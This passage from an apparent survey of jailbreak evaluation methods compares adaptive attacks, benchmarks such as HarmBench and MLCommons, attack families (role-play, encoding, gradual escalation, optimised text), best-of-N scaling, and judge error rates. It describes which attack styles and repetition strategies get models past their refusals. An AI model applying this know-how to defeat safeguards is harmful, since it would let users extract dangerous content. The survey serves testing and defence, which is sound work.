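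Developers of new jailbreak defences now often attack their own work. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence by running two known attack methods directly against the defended model, and on one model both the new defence and a rival scored about 97%. Running the attacks directly is a better test than replaying old prompts. But almost all of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their own designers, so an outside attack would be more convincing.

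A designer's tests can come close to a flaw and still miss it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how a separate team made only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers and reached a 100% success rate against the defense. The evidence for the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is stronger, because the people who attacked it for thousands of hours could change their approach.

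### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot have far less, and a defence that stops them is worth having even if a well-funded laboratory could break it.

They answer that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the defence and not the attacker's limits. They accept a defence that relies on a computation too large for anyone to perform, as encryption does, but not one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors.

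The figures support this claim for the search attack, which often needed few queries. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude the scenarios where it failed, so they somewhat understate the queries needed.

The objection is stronger against the attacker's other advantages. When the team attacked a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which most users would never see. Few attackers could retrain a capable model that has no safety training. A hosted service can suspend an account after repeated blocked requests, and the experiments didn't include that risk.

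Knowing a defense's design also helps the attacker. On one open-weight model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it. Even 76% is a bad result for the defense, so MELON's weakness doesn't depend on a perfectly informed attacker.

Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. To decide whether a filter is worth using, a developer needs to know how much effort it adds for an attacker, which a success rate alone doesn't measure.

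### Tailored attacks are hard to compare

Tailoring the attack to each target is the most realistic test, but it means every target faces a different test. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence, and mostly kept the benchmark from the paper that introduced it. They note that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences. The attack success rates of 98% for RPO and 96% for MetaSecAlign come from different attacks on different tasks, so the two-point difference doesn't show which defence is stronger.

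Even a carefully described attack can give different results when different teams run it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from 71% to 85% for one published attack on one model, using several reasonable set-ups that all included a system prompt. If two teams tailor their attacks separately, their results will reflect differences like these as well as differences in skill.

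A fixed set avoids this problem but can still be unfair, because saved attacks are likely to be hardest on the model that the testers used to develop them. Jain and colleagues saved the attack sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed them on all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% on the other two. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 did often break Gemini (26 of 36 trials), but those developed against Gemini rarely broke GPT-5.4 (6 of 114).

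One compromise is to fix the attacker instead of the attacks. In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues used the same attacker models, instructions and limit of 15 rounds against every target, but let the attackers write new prompts each time. The procedure is then the same for every target, although the same number of rounds may not mean the same effort. Their results still don't distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.4, because the difference between 7.9% and 9.5% could easily be due to chance.

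Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses, which the totals don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per target, Opus failed 38 times and Gemini 12 in a scenario that tested whether the model would reveal a password. In another scenario, where the attacker faked a reviewer's approval of a paper, Gemini failed 47 times and Opus never did. A different mix of scenarios could reverse their ranking.

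The choice of attacker model also matters, because a model may miss some weaknesses or refuse to write certain attacks. For each target, the three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they used three times as many contests.

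## How should a test cover many styles of attack?

A test needs several kinds of attack because a model that resists one jailbreak may fail against another. The tester has to choose the harmful requests, the attacks, and which attacks to use with which requests, and then decide how to combine the attack success rates. Any of these choices can change which of two models looks safer.

### From HarmBench to tests that keep up

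Before 2024, researchers tended to test each new attack with their own requests and their own scoring. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. Nobody had standardised the maximum length of the model's answers, which alone could change an attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed the length, ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence was effective in every case.

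In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published a smaller set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to check for over-refusal. They standardised the requests and the scoring but did not fix which attacks to use, because they expected attackers to adapt to each defence. They also published successful jailbreak prompts so that others could check and reuse them.

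Researchers still use these benchmarks. For example, Xu and colleagues took the requests for a 2026 comparison from HarmBench. But the original lists of attacks are now dated, and later projects have extended the benchmarks. MLCommons added a formal classification of attacks and keeps its own attacks secret, while FAR.AI composes new attacks from known techniques.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, tried to solve the ageing problem with AI agents that turn a paper about an attack into working code, in 28 minutes on average. They rebuilt 30 attacks this way and ran them on ten models with the same requests and judge. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The typical difference was 5.7 points, and the largest was 20. An automatically rebuilt attack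 can therefore be noticeably weaker or stronger than the original.

### Which requests to attack

HarmBench has 510 requests based on the usage policies of four AI companies. Some include a document or an image that the model has to work on, so that a search engine couldn't easily supply the answer. This makes the test more relevant to misuse, because a refusal does little to prevent harm if the same information is easy to find online.

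*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes a more elaborate selection. MLCommons put about 12,000 public requests to 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. Within each hazard category, it then took the 75 requests that the most models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 from each of the eleven categories, 264 in total, preferring short, clear requests that an attack could easily rewrite. MLCommons left out specialised advice, where a violation usually means only that the model omitted a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

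This procedure makes the effect of an attack easier to see. If models already answer a request, an attack can make little difference. If no model ever answers it, the request may not lead to anything harmful. But the 264 requests are not a random sample, so the results don't estimate how often a model would fail on harmful requests in general. The numbers are also small. Eight models each received 24 plain requests about violent crime, so the reported baseline of 1.56% unsafe responses is three out of 192.

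### Which attacks to include

Most tests draw on some of the following families.

| Family | General idea | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Puts the request in a story or has the model play a character | Whether a fictional frame changes the model's judgement |
| Encoding | Disguises the request with a cipher, odd spelling or a rare language | Whether safeguards recognise harm in unfamiliar text |
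| Gradual escalation | Works towards the request over a conversation | Whether safeguards take the whole conversation into account |
| Automated rewriting | Has another AI model rewrite the request, often after seeing the target's replies | Whether refusals hold up against persistence |
| Optimised text | Uses a program to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely | Whether the model has weaknesses that no person would think to try |

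The families overlap, because an automated rewriter may well produce role-play prompts. Fang and colleagues therefore classify each attack both by how it searches for a prompt and by how the prompt disguises the request. Under that scheme, a test with ten automated rewriters covers only one disguise if they all write fictional scenes.

MLCommons sorts single-message attacks into eight categories containing seventeen mechanisms, and puts each attack under its main mechanism. Version 1.0 used twelve attacks, at least one from each category, but MLCommons dropped the results for one attack because the judge couldn't handle it, which left one category without results. A classification like this lets readers see what a test is missing, though it doesn't guarantee good coverage. Version 1.0 is missing results for at least six of the seventeen mechanisms and for all multi-turn attacks.

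Applying every attack to every request, as MLCommons did in version 0.5, quickly produces a large number of prompts. Twelve attacks on 264 requests would make 3,168 prompts per model. Stacking those attacks in pairs would add another 66 prompts per request, so large tests usually have to sample from the combinations.

Testers also have to decide how much to publish. Chao and colleagues released their prompts so that other researchers could reproduce the results and train models to resist the attacks. But publishing the prompts also lets developers train on the test itself. HarmBench asks developers not to tune on 410 of its requests, but this relies on their honesty.

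MLCommons withholds its attacks and the details of its judge, but lets authorised auditors inspect both. The base requests in version 1.0, however, came from a public set. MLCommons publishes each model's overall result, but reports results by attack category only as averages over all eight models, so someone choosing between two of them can't see which kind of attack each handles worst. MLCommons says it will publish each model's results by category once it can attach margins of error.

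### The strongest attack depends on the model

In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time. The rate was 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, and 12% to 15% for encoding and three other categories. The rate for encoding may be low partly because some models couldn't decode the request.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, got nearly the opposite result on seven small open models. Disguised text was their strongest family, at 62.3%. But that figure counts partly harmful answers, and their judge rated only 7.1% of the responses as fully harmful. They hadn't validated the judge, so this is weak evidence that encoding works well in general. Still, Microsoft's Phi-4-14B scored 62% on disguised text and 32% or less on each of the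 other four families, so a test without disguised text would have made the model look much safer.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average success rate ranged from about 18% for the weakest attack to 67% for the strongest. A single attack's success rate can also vary widely between models. LLM-Adaptive, for example, succeeded on more than 90% of requests to six of the models and at most 5% of requests to the other four.

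To measure this unevenness, they use a concentration index borrowed from economics. If an attack has success rates a₁ to a_N on N models, and S is the sum of those rates, then:

Concentration = (a₁/S)² + (a₂/S)² + … + (a_N/S)²

With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10 on the index, and an attack that works on only one model scores 1. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, and the most evenly successful attacks scored 0.11. The index doesn't measure strength, so an attack with a 1% success rate on every model also scores 0.10. The attacks that were both strong and broad mostly used human-designed strategies or several turns of conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks work because safety training consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges.

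They also tested transfer by writing prompts against four models and then trying them on three others. Average success on the new models ranged from 43% for LLM-Adaptive to 4% for an attack based on ciphers. Their transfer ratio is the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on the original one. The attack with the highest ratio, 2.62, succeeded only 11% of the time on the new models, but it had done even worse on the originals, which were probably better defended. A transfer ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the success rates behind it.

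A tester can't safely choose attacks based on what worked on an earlier model. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that learn from the target's replies with attacks that generate many candidate prompts and keep the best. Learning from replies worked better on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%), but generating many candidates worked better on the newer GPT-5.1 (50.9% against 26.8%).

### Three ways to combine the results

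Suppose a tester runs three attacks on the same 100 requests to two invented models.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Worst case | Broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 60% | 23.3% | 60% | 60% to 70% |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% to 75% |

Model A is slightly better on the mean, but B is far better on the worst case. The last column is a range because the share of requests broken by at least one attack depends on how much the attacks overlap. If all three attacks break the same 25 requests to B, that share is 25%. If each breaks a different 25, it is 75%, and B does worse than A. The tester needs each attack's result on every request to calculate the share, because the three success rates alone don't show the overlap.

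For m attacks with success rates ASR₁ to ASRₘ on n requests, the three figures are:

Mean = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₘ) / m

Worst case = the largest of ASR₁, ASR₂, …, ASRₘ

Any-attack rate = (number of requests broken by at least one attack) / n

The mean can never exceed the worst case, and the worst case can never exceed the any-attack rate.

The mean estimates how often an attack picked at random from the list would succeed. It suits a developer who wants to track broad progress on a fixed list, but few attackers choose at random. It also gives every attack the same weight, however many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attack uses. In Xu and colleagues' tests on one small model, attacks used from about 900 to about 444,000 tokens.

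The worst case shows how often an attacker would succeed by using the single most effective attack on every request. It is the most useful of the three measures for a developer worried about one jailbreak spreading online. The any-attack rate covers an attacker who tries each attack on the list until one works. It is the best guide when even one harmful answer could have serious consequences, as with weapons.

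A model's mean attack success rate can be far below its worst case. In Fang and colleagues' tests, 30 attacks on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had a mean success rate of only 9.13%. Half of them never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same mean, 23.2% and 23.6%, but their worst cases were 79.5% and 64.0%. Their weaknesses also differed, as the attack that worked best on Gemini succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude.

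The worst case and the any-attack rate are more sensitive to errors than the mean. The highest of many measured rates is often partly luck, so the attack that produced it is worth rerunning on fresh requests. The judge's false alarms also build up in the any-attack rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 45% of requests after 30 attacks. Adding attacks can never lower the any-attack rate, so a fair comparison needs the same list of attacks for both models.

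### What happens when the attack is a conversation

HarmBench and the MLCommons text benchmarks use single messages. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection.

Cisco gave each model 2,006 single-turn prompts. For the multi-turn test, it ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. The attacker could adapt after each reply and used five strategies: role-play, ambiguous context, rephrasing a refused request, splitting a task into parts, and gradual escalation. Cisco tested the base models, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product may have.

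| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
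| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Nova 2 Lite on single-turn attacks, but the order reverses on multi-turn attacks, where Nova 2 Lite has the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model.

For Nova Lite, the single-turn figure is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve, because anyone attacking it could send the single-turn prompts, which worked 63.61% of the time. The lower multi-turn success rates for Amazon's models don't mean that conversation makes them safe.

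It is also unclear how much of each change comes from the conversation itself. Conley and Chang don't report using the same base requests in both tests. Hate speech and profanity had the highest success rates in the single-turn test, while murder had the highest in the multi-turn test. Cisco deliberately included prompts that had a high success rate, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

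The multi-turn figures give the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained almost five attacks on average. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could therefore be much higher. Attacks within a conversation are probably related, which makes the results less precise than they would be with 6,986 independent attacks. Gemini's rise is much too large to be chance, but a two-point difference between two Claude models could be.

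The choice of strategy mattered less than the choice of model. The average attack success rate across all models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, while the best and worst models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart within each strategy. Grok with reasoning off did badly on all five strategies and probably accounts for the highest rates. Turning reasoning on roughly halved its multi-turn attack success rate, so a tester should use the same reasoning setting that customers will use.

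Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish an attack success rate for each strategy, and that organisations review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models would need a review. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is plausible, but the study tested models without added guardrails, so it can't show how much they would help.

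### One attack can have many success rates

Even a single attack comes in many versions. A tester can change the template, the number of rounds or the number of examples in the prompt, and each version may succeed on different requests. Most results tables include only one version of each attack, often the strongest one the tester found.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that testers should report how success varies across these versions. It examines two attacks, including PAIR, in which an AI model repeatedly rewrites the request. For both attacks, other versions worked on requests where the best version failed. A developer who defended only against the version in the main reported result could leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

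The paper proposes two measures to report alongside the usual headline rate. The first shows whether that rate is typical of the versions tested, and the second shows how many more requests succeed when the attacker can use any version. Suppose five versions of an attack succeed on 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 70% of requests, and together they succeed on 85%. The headline rate of 70% is far above the median of 15%, so it isn't typical of the five. It also leaves out another 15% of requests, on which only the other versions succeed.

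The choice of version can even reverse the order of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that hides it in a layered story. On the small open model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 points. But it could use up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack had one. With five responses each, the story attack led by 50 points. This change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

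Choosing the strongest version of each attack can also be unfair to some models. For version 1.0, MLCommons tried different settings for each attack on about 15 practice requests and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the eight models in the benchmark, and MLCommons acknowledges that this may make it look more vulnerable than it is. Different settings might have worked better against the other models, so the benchmark may understate how vulnerable they are.

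Testing every version of an attack takes many runs, but a tester can choose a modest set of versions in advance and run them all on every model. The tester can then report each attack's median success rate, its highest rate, and the share of requests for which at least one version succeeded. The set has to be the same for each model because every extra version gives the attacker another chance.

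## How does the number of tries change the score?

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An attacker can exploit this by sending the same prompt again. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on how many tries the tester allows, even when the model and the attack stay the same.

### From one try to many

Suppose an attack on one base request succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, two tries both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The attacker needs only one success, so:

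Success within K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 98% chance within 392.

The formula doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal, because p then changes from one try to the next. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI safety testing, notes that near-duplicate prompts, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve as the number of tries increases.

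### Why the average hides so much

Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If a test has n base requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected ASR is the average over all of them:

Success within K tries = 1 − (1/n) × [(1 − p₁)^K + (1 − p₂)^K + … + (1 − pₙ)^K]

With one try, the score is the mean of the probabilities, which is the one-shot rate. The score for more tries also depends on how widely the probabilities are spread.

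In a hypothetical comparison of two models, each attack on model A has a 2% chance of succeeding, whatever the request. Each attack on model B has a 50% chance of succeeding on a tenth of the requests and no chance on the rest.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

Model A looks safer than Model B for up to five tries, but far less safe after 100. Model B's attack success rate can't rise above 10%, because it refuses the other 90% of requests no matter how many times the attacker tries.

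The spread of p across requests matters even when two models have the same mean. A third model with p = 0.05 on every request would match B's one-shot rate of 5%, but its rate would exceed 99% after 100 tries. A tester who tries each request once can't tell these two models apart. For a given mean, the rate within K tries is highest when every request is equally easy, because an uneven spread means more tries are wasted on requests that are already broken.

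B isn't necessarily the better choice. If the tenth of requests that B handles poorly includes the weapons requests, an attacker who wants help with a weapon will usually get it within two or three tries.

The ranking of real attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One used an attacker model trained to write text that weakens refusals, and the other made small random changes to the request. The trained attacker did better with one try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

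Temperature can change how much the chance of success varies across requests without changing the average. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 plain requests under each of 49 settings, using Meta's Llama 2 models. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the success rate within 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but they gave some requests with practically no chance of success a small chance per try, which often produces a success within 49 tries.

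### When the extra tries do the work

Some published comparisons give one attack far more tries than another. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B. They reported 31% for GCG, which searches for text to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measured different things.

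For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search but sampled only one response to the final prompt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using prompts produced during its search.

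Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request, but gave the plain requests only one try. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60% on Llama 2.

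The 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most responses. A bigger problem is that many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The experiment shows that the original study needed a fairer baseline, but not that 83% of truly harmful requests would get a useful answer.

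Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 50 requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the unmodified requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B. With 100 responses to each of the same unmodified requests, the ASR was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. The 100% came from a judge that only checked for refusal phrases and so counted incoherent answers as successes. An informal manual review found a rate of about 42%.

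Both teams conclude that a new jailbreak should have to beat plain requests sent the same number of times. Otherwise its apparent strength may come entirely from the extra tries.

### Best-of-N and the power law

Resending a request works better if the attacker varies it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes before every try, for example to the capitalisation, and stopped when a response counted as harmful or after N tries, where N plays the same role as K. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every response that the automatic judge flagged.

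A single plain try succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of them with 100 tries and 78% with 10,000.

The random changes accounted for much of this. On three leading models, Best-of-N with 500 tries succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the plain text. Resending alone was therefore much weaker here than on Llama 2, where Chouldechova and colleagues had used a higher temperature and many harmless requests. Success also depended partly on chance. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had already worked, only about 20% of the responses were harmful, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak doesn't show that the developer has fixed it.

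They found that the ASR rose roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a × K^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell by nearly half for every tenfold increase in tries between 100 and 10,000. The attack success rate kept rising with more tries, but each further gain took many more tries.

The power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Under the formula for a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than under a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that single requests follow the exponential formula in the Best-of-N data.

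If each try succeeds 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the time on four groups of requests, an attacker needs about 7 tries for an even chance of breaking a request in the first group, and about 70, 700 and 7,000 for the others. With ten times as many tries, the attacker breaks roughly one more group, so the average attack success rate (ASR) climbs slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this average follows a power law only if enough requests have a per-try success probability very close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

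### Predicting thousands of tries from a hundred

Measuring success within 10,000 tries on 159 requests takes up to 1.59 million responses per model. Testers would rather make a hundred tries per request and use the results to predict the success rate at 10,000.

The obvious method of estimating each request's p from its share of successes can miss requests that would succeed with more tries. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. If its true p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

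Extending a fitted power law has problems too. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual fitting method assumes the points on the curve are independent, but they all come from the same responses. The fitted line can also predict a success rate above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies across all the requests. They assume it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each request. A request with no successes is then evidence that p is small, but not that it is zero. They checked the forecasts against 10,000 real samples for each of 100 to 200 tasks per dataset, including jailbreak requests, mathematics and programming. Of the methods they compared, theirs came closest to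 the measured results.

Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to three jailbreak methods. They start from ASRₙ, the success rate measured within n tries, and extend it to K tries:

Success within K tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASRₙ) × (n/K)^α

The exponent α, one of the two beta parameters, determines how quickly the share of unbroken requests falls as the number of tries grows. Suppose attacks break 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Increasing the tries to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. That share would fall from 40% to about 16%, for a predicted ASR of 84%.

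Feng and colleagues made 100 tries per request, forecast the attack success rate at 1,000 tries, and then measured it. These are their results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of their two judges.

| Attack | Measured at 1,000 tries | Obvious method | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker (ADV-LLM) | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Small random changes | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model (Jailbreak-R1) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

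Across all twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for the beta method and 12.04 for the obvious method. The beta method's largest error was six points. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve cases, so a developer should assume they make the model look slightly safer than it is.

The same fit can estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to predict that random changes would break 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B after 466 tries. The measured number was 484. Two of their other forecasts were less accurate. They predicted 382 tries when the measured number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

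These forecasts extend the data tenfold at most. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the beta method on a hundredfold extension, from 100 tries to 10,000, on two small Qwen models and found its forecasts less reliable. The beta method implies a power law whose exponent is fixed when there are many tries, but the measured exponent kept rising. A method that assumes a different distribution of difficulty fitted better. Its forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method's were off by 1.7 on one Qwen model and nearly 2 on the other.

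The better fit, however, required more responses than the 10,000 tries it predicted. Biroli fitted it to 300 responses for each of 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request. The main attack also added noise inside the model, which a user of a hosted service couldn't do. The experiment is good evidence against a fixed power law on these models, but it doesn't give testers a way to predict results at a hundred times as many tries from a small number of responses.

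The far end of any curve also depends heavily on a few requests. Once attacks have broken nearly everything else, the ASR approaches 100% exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest request alone. When Biroli repeated the calculation with different numbers of requests, this change came later in larger sets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the difference to attack strength, with weak attacks producing a power law and strong ones producing exponential growth. Biroli's result explains his own data well, but his model doesn't cover the optimised attacks that the other paper tested, so both explanations may be right in different settings.

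Developers also face many users who each send different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of a small set of prompts was to produce dangerous chemical or biological information. They then used the ten highest estimates to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful as an early warning, but with an error of that size, the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

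None of these methods covers attackers who adapt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaking, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt. Adaptive attackers could succeed much sooner than forecast.

### Why testers should publish the whole curve

If a report gives the rate at only one number of tries, its author can choose the number that makes the model look best. In the invented example, A's developer could report the result after one try and B's developer the result after 100, and both models would look good. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the results as a sequence. NIST found in its work on AI agent hijacking that testing over several attempts may give more realistic results.

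The curve costs little extra once a tester has made many tries. Suppose the tester makes b tries on a request and s of them succeed. The chance that K tries drawn at random from those b include at least one success is:

1 − C(b − s, K) / C(b, K)

C(b, K) is the number of ways to choose K tries from b. If 2 of 100 tries succeed, the chance of at least one success in 10 tries is about 19%. Averaging this chance over all requests gives one point on the curve. The tester can repeat the calculation for every K up to 100 without querying the model again.

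This works only if the tester makes all b tries on every request. Many attack programs stop at the first success, which saves money but leaves no count of successes. A request that first succeeded on the third try might have p = 0.9 or p = 0.05. A tester who stops early should say so in the report.

Publishing the number of tries and successes for each request is most useful, because readers can then calculate the curve themselves and see whether the failures are concentrated in a few requests. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend running plain requests with the same settings and the same number of responses. Plotting the attack and plain-request curves together would show how much the attack adds to the effect of repetition alone. The forecast part of a curve should look different from the measured part and have its own margin of error.

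The judge's false alarms build up over many tries, as they do over many attacks, so successes that first appear after many tries need the most checking. A try can also use much more resources with one attack than with another.

If two models' curves cross, the report should give the number of tries at which they do. A service that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests might reasonably choose model A, which is harder to jailbreak in a few tries, while one that allows thousands of automated queries would probably be better off with model B.

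## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how do their errors affect the score?

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on a judge, which can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

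### From keyword lists to human experts

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which usually checks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any response without one as a success. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that most relied on keywords. Such rules count gibberish as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, and they can count a harmful answer as a refusal because it includes the word "illegally".

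Switching from a rule-based judge to a model judge can reverse how two systems rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the ASR under a rule was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Trained classifiers are models built specifically to sort responses into harmful and harmless. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four of these classifiers on 100 responses that people had labelled, half of which were harmful. They then had another model rewrite the responses as stories, without changing which ones were harmful.

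| Classifier | False alarms | Harmful responses missed | Missed when rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. But HarmBench's classifier missed three times as many harmful responses when they read like stories. Role-play jailbreaks often produce stories, so this classifier could make a model look safer against role-play than it is.

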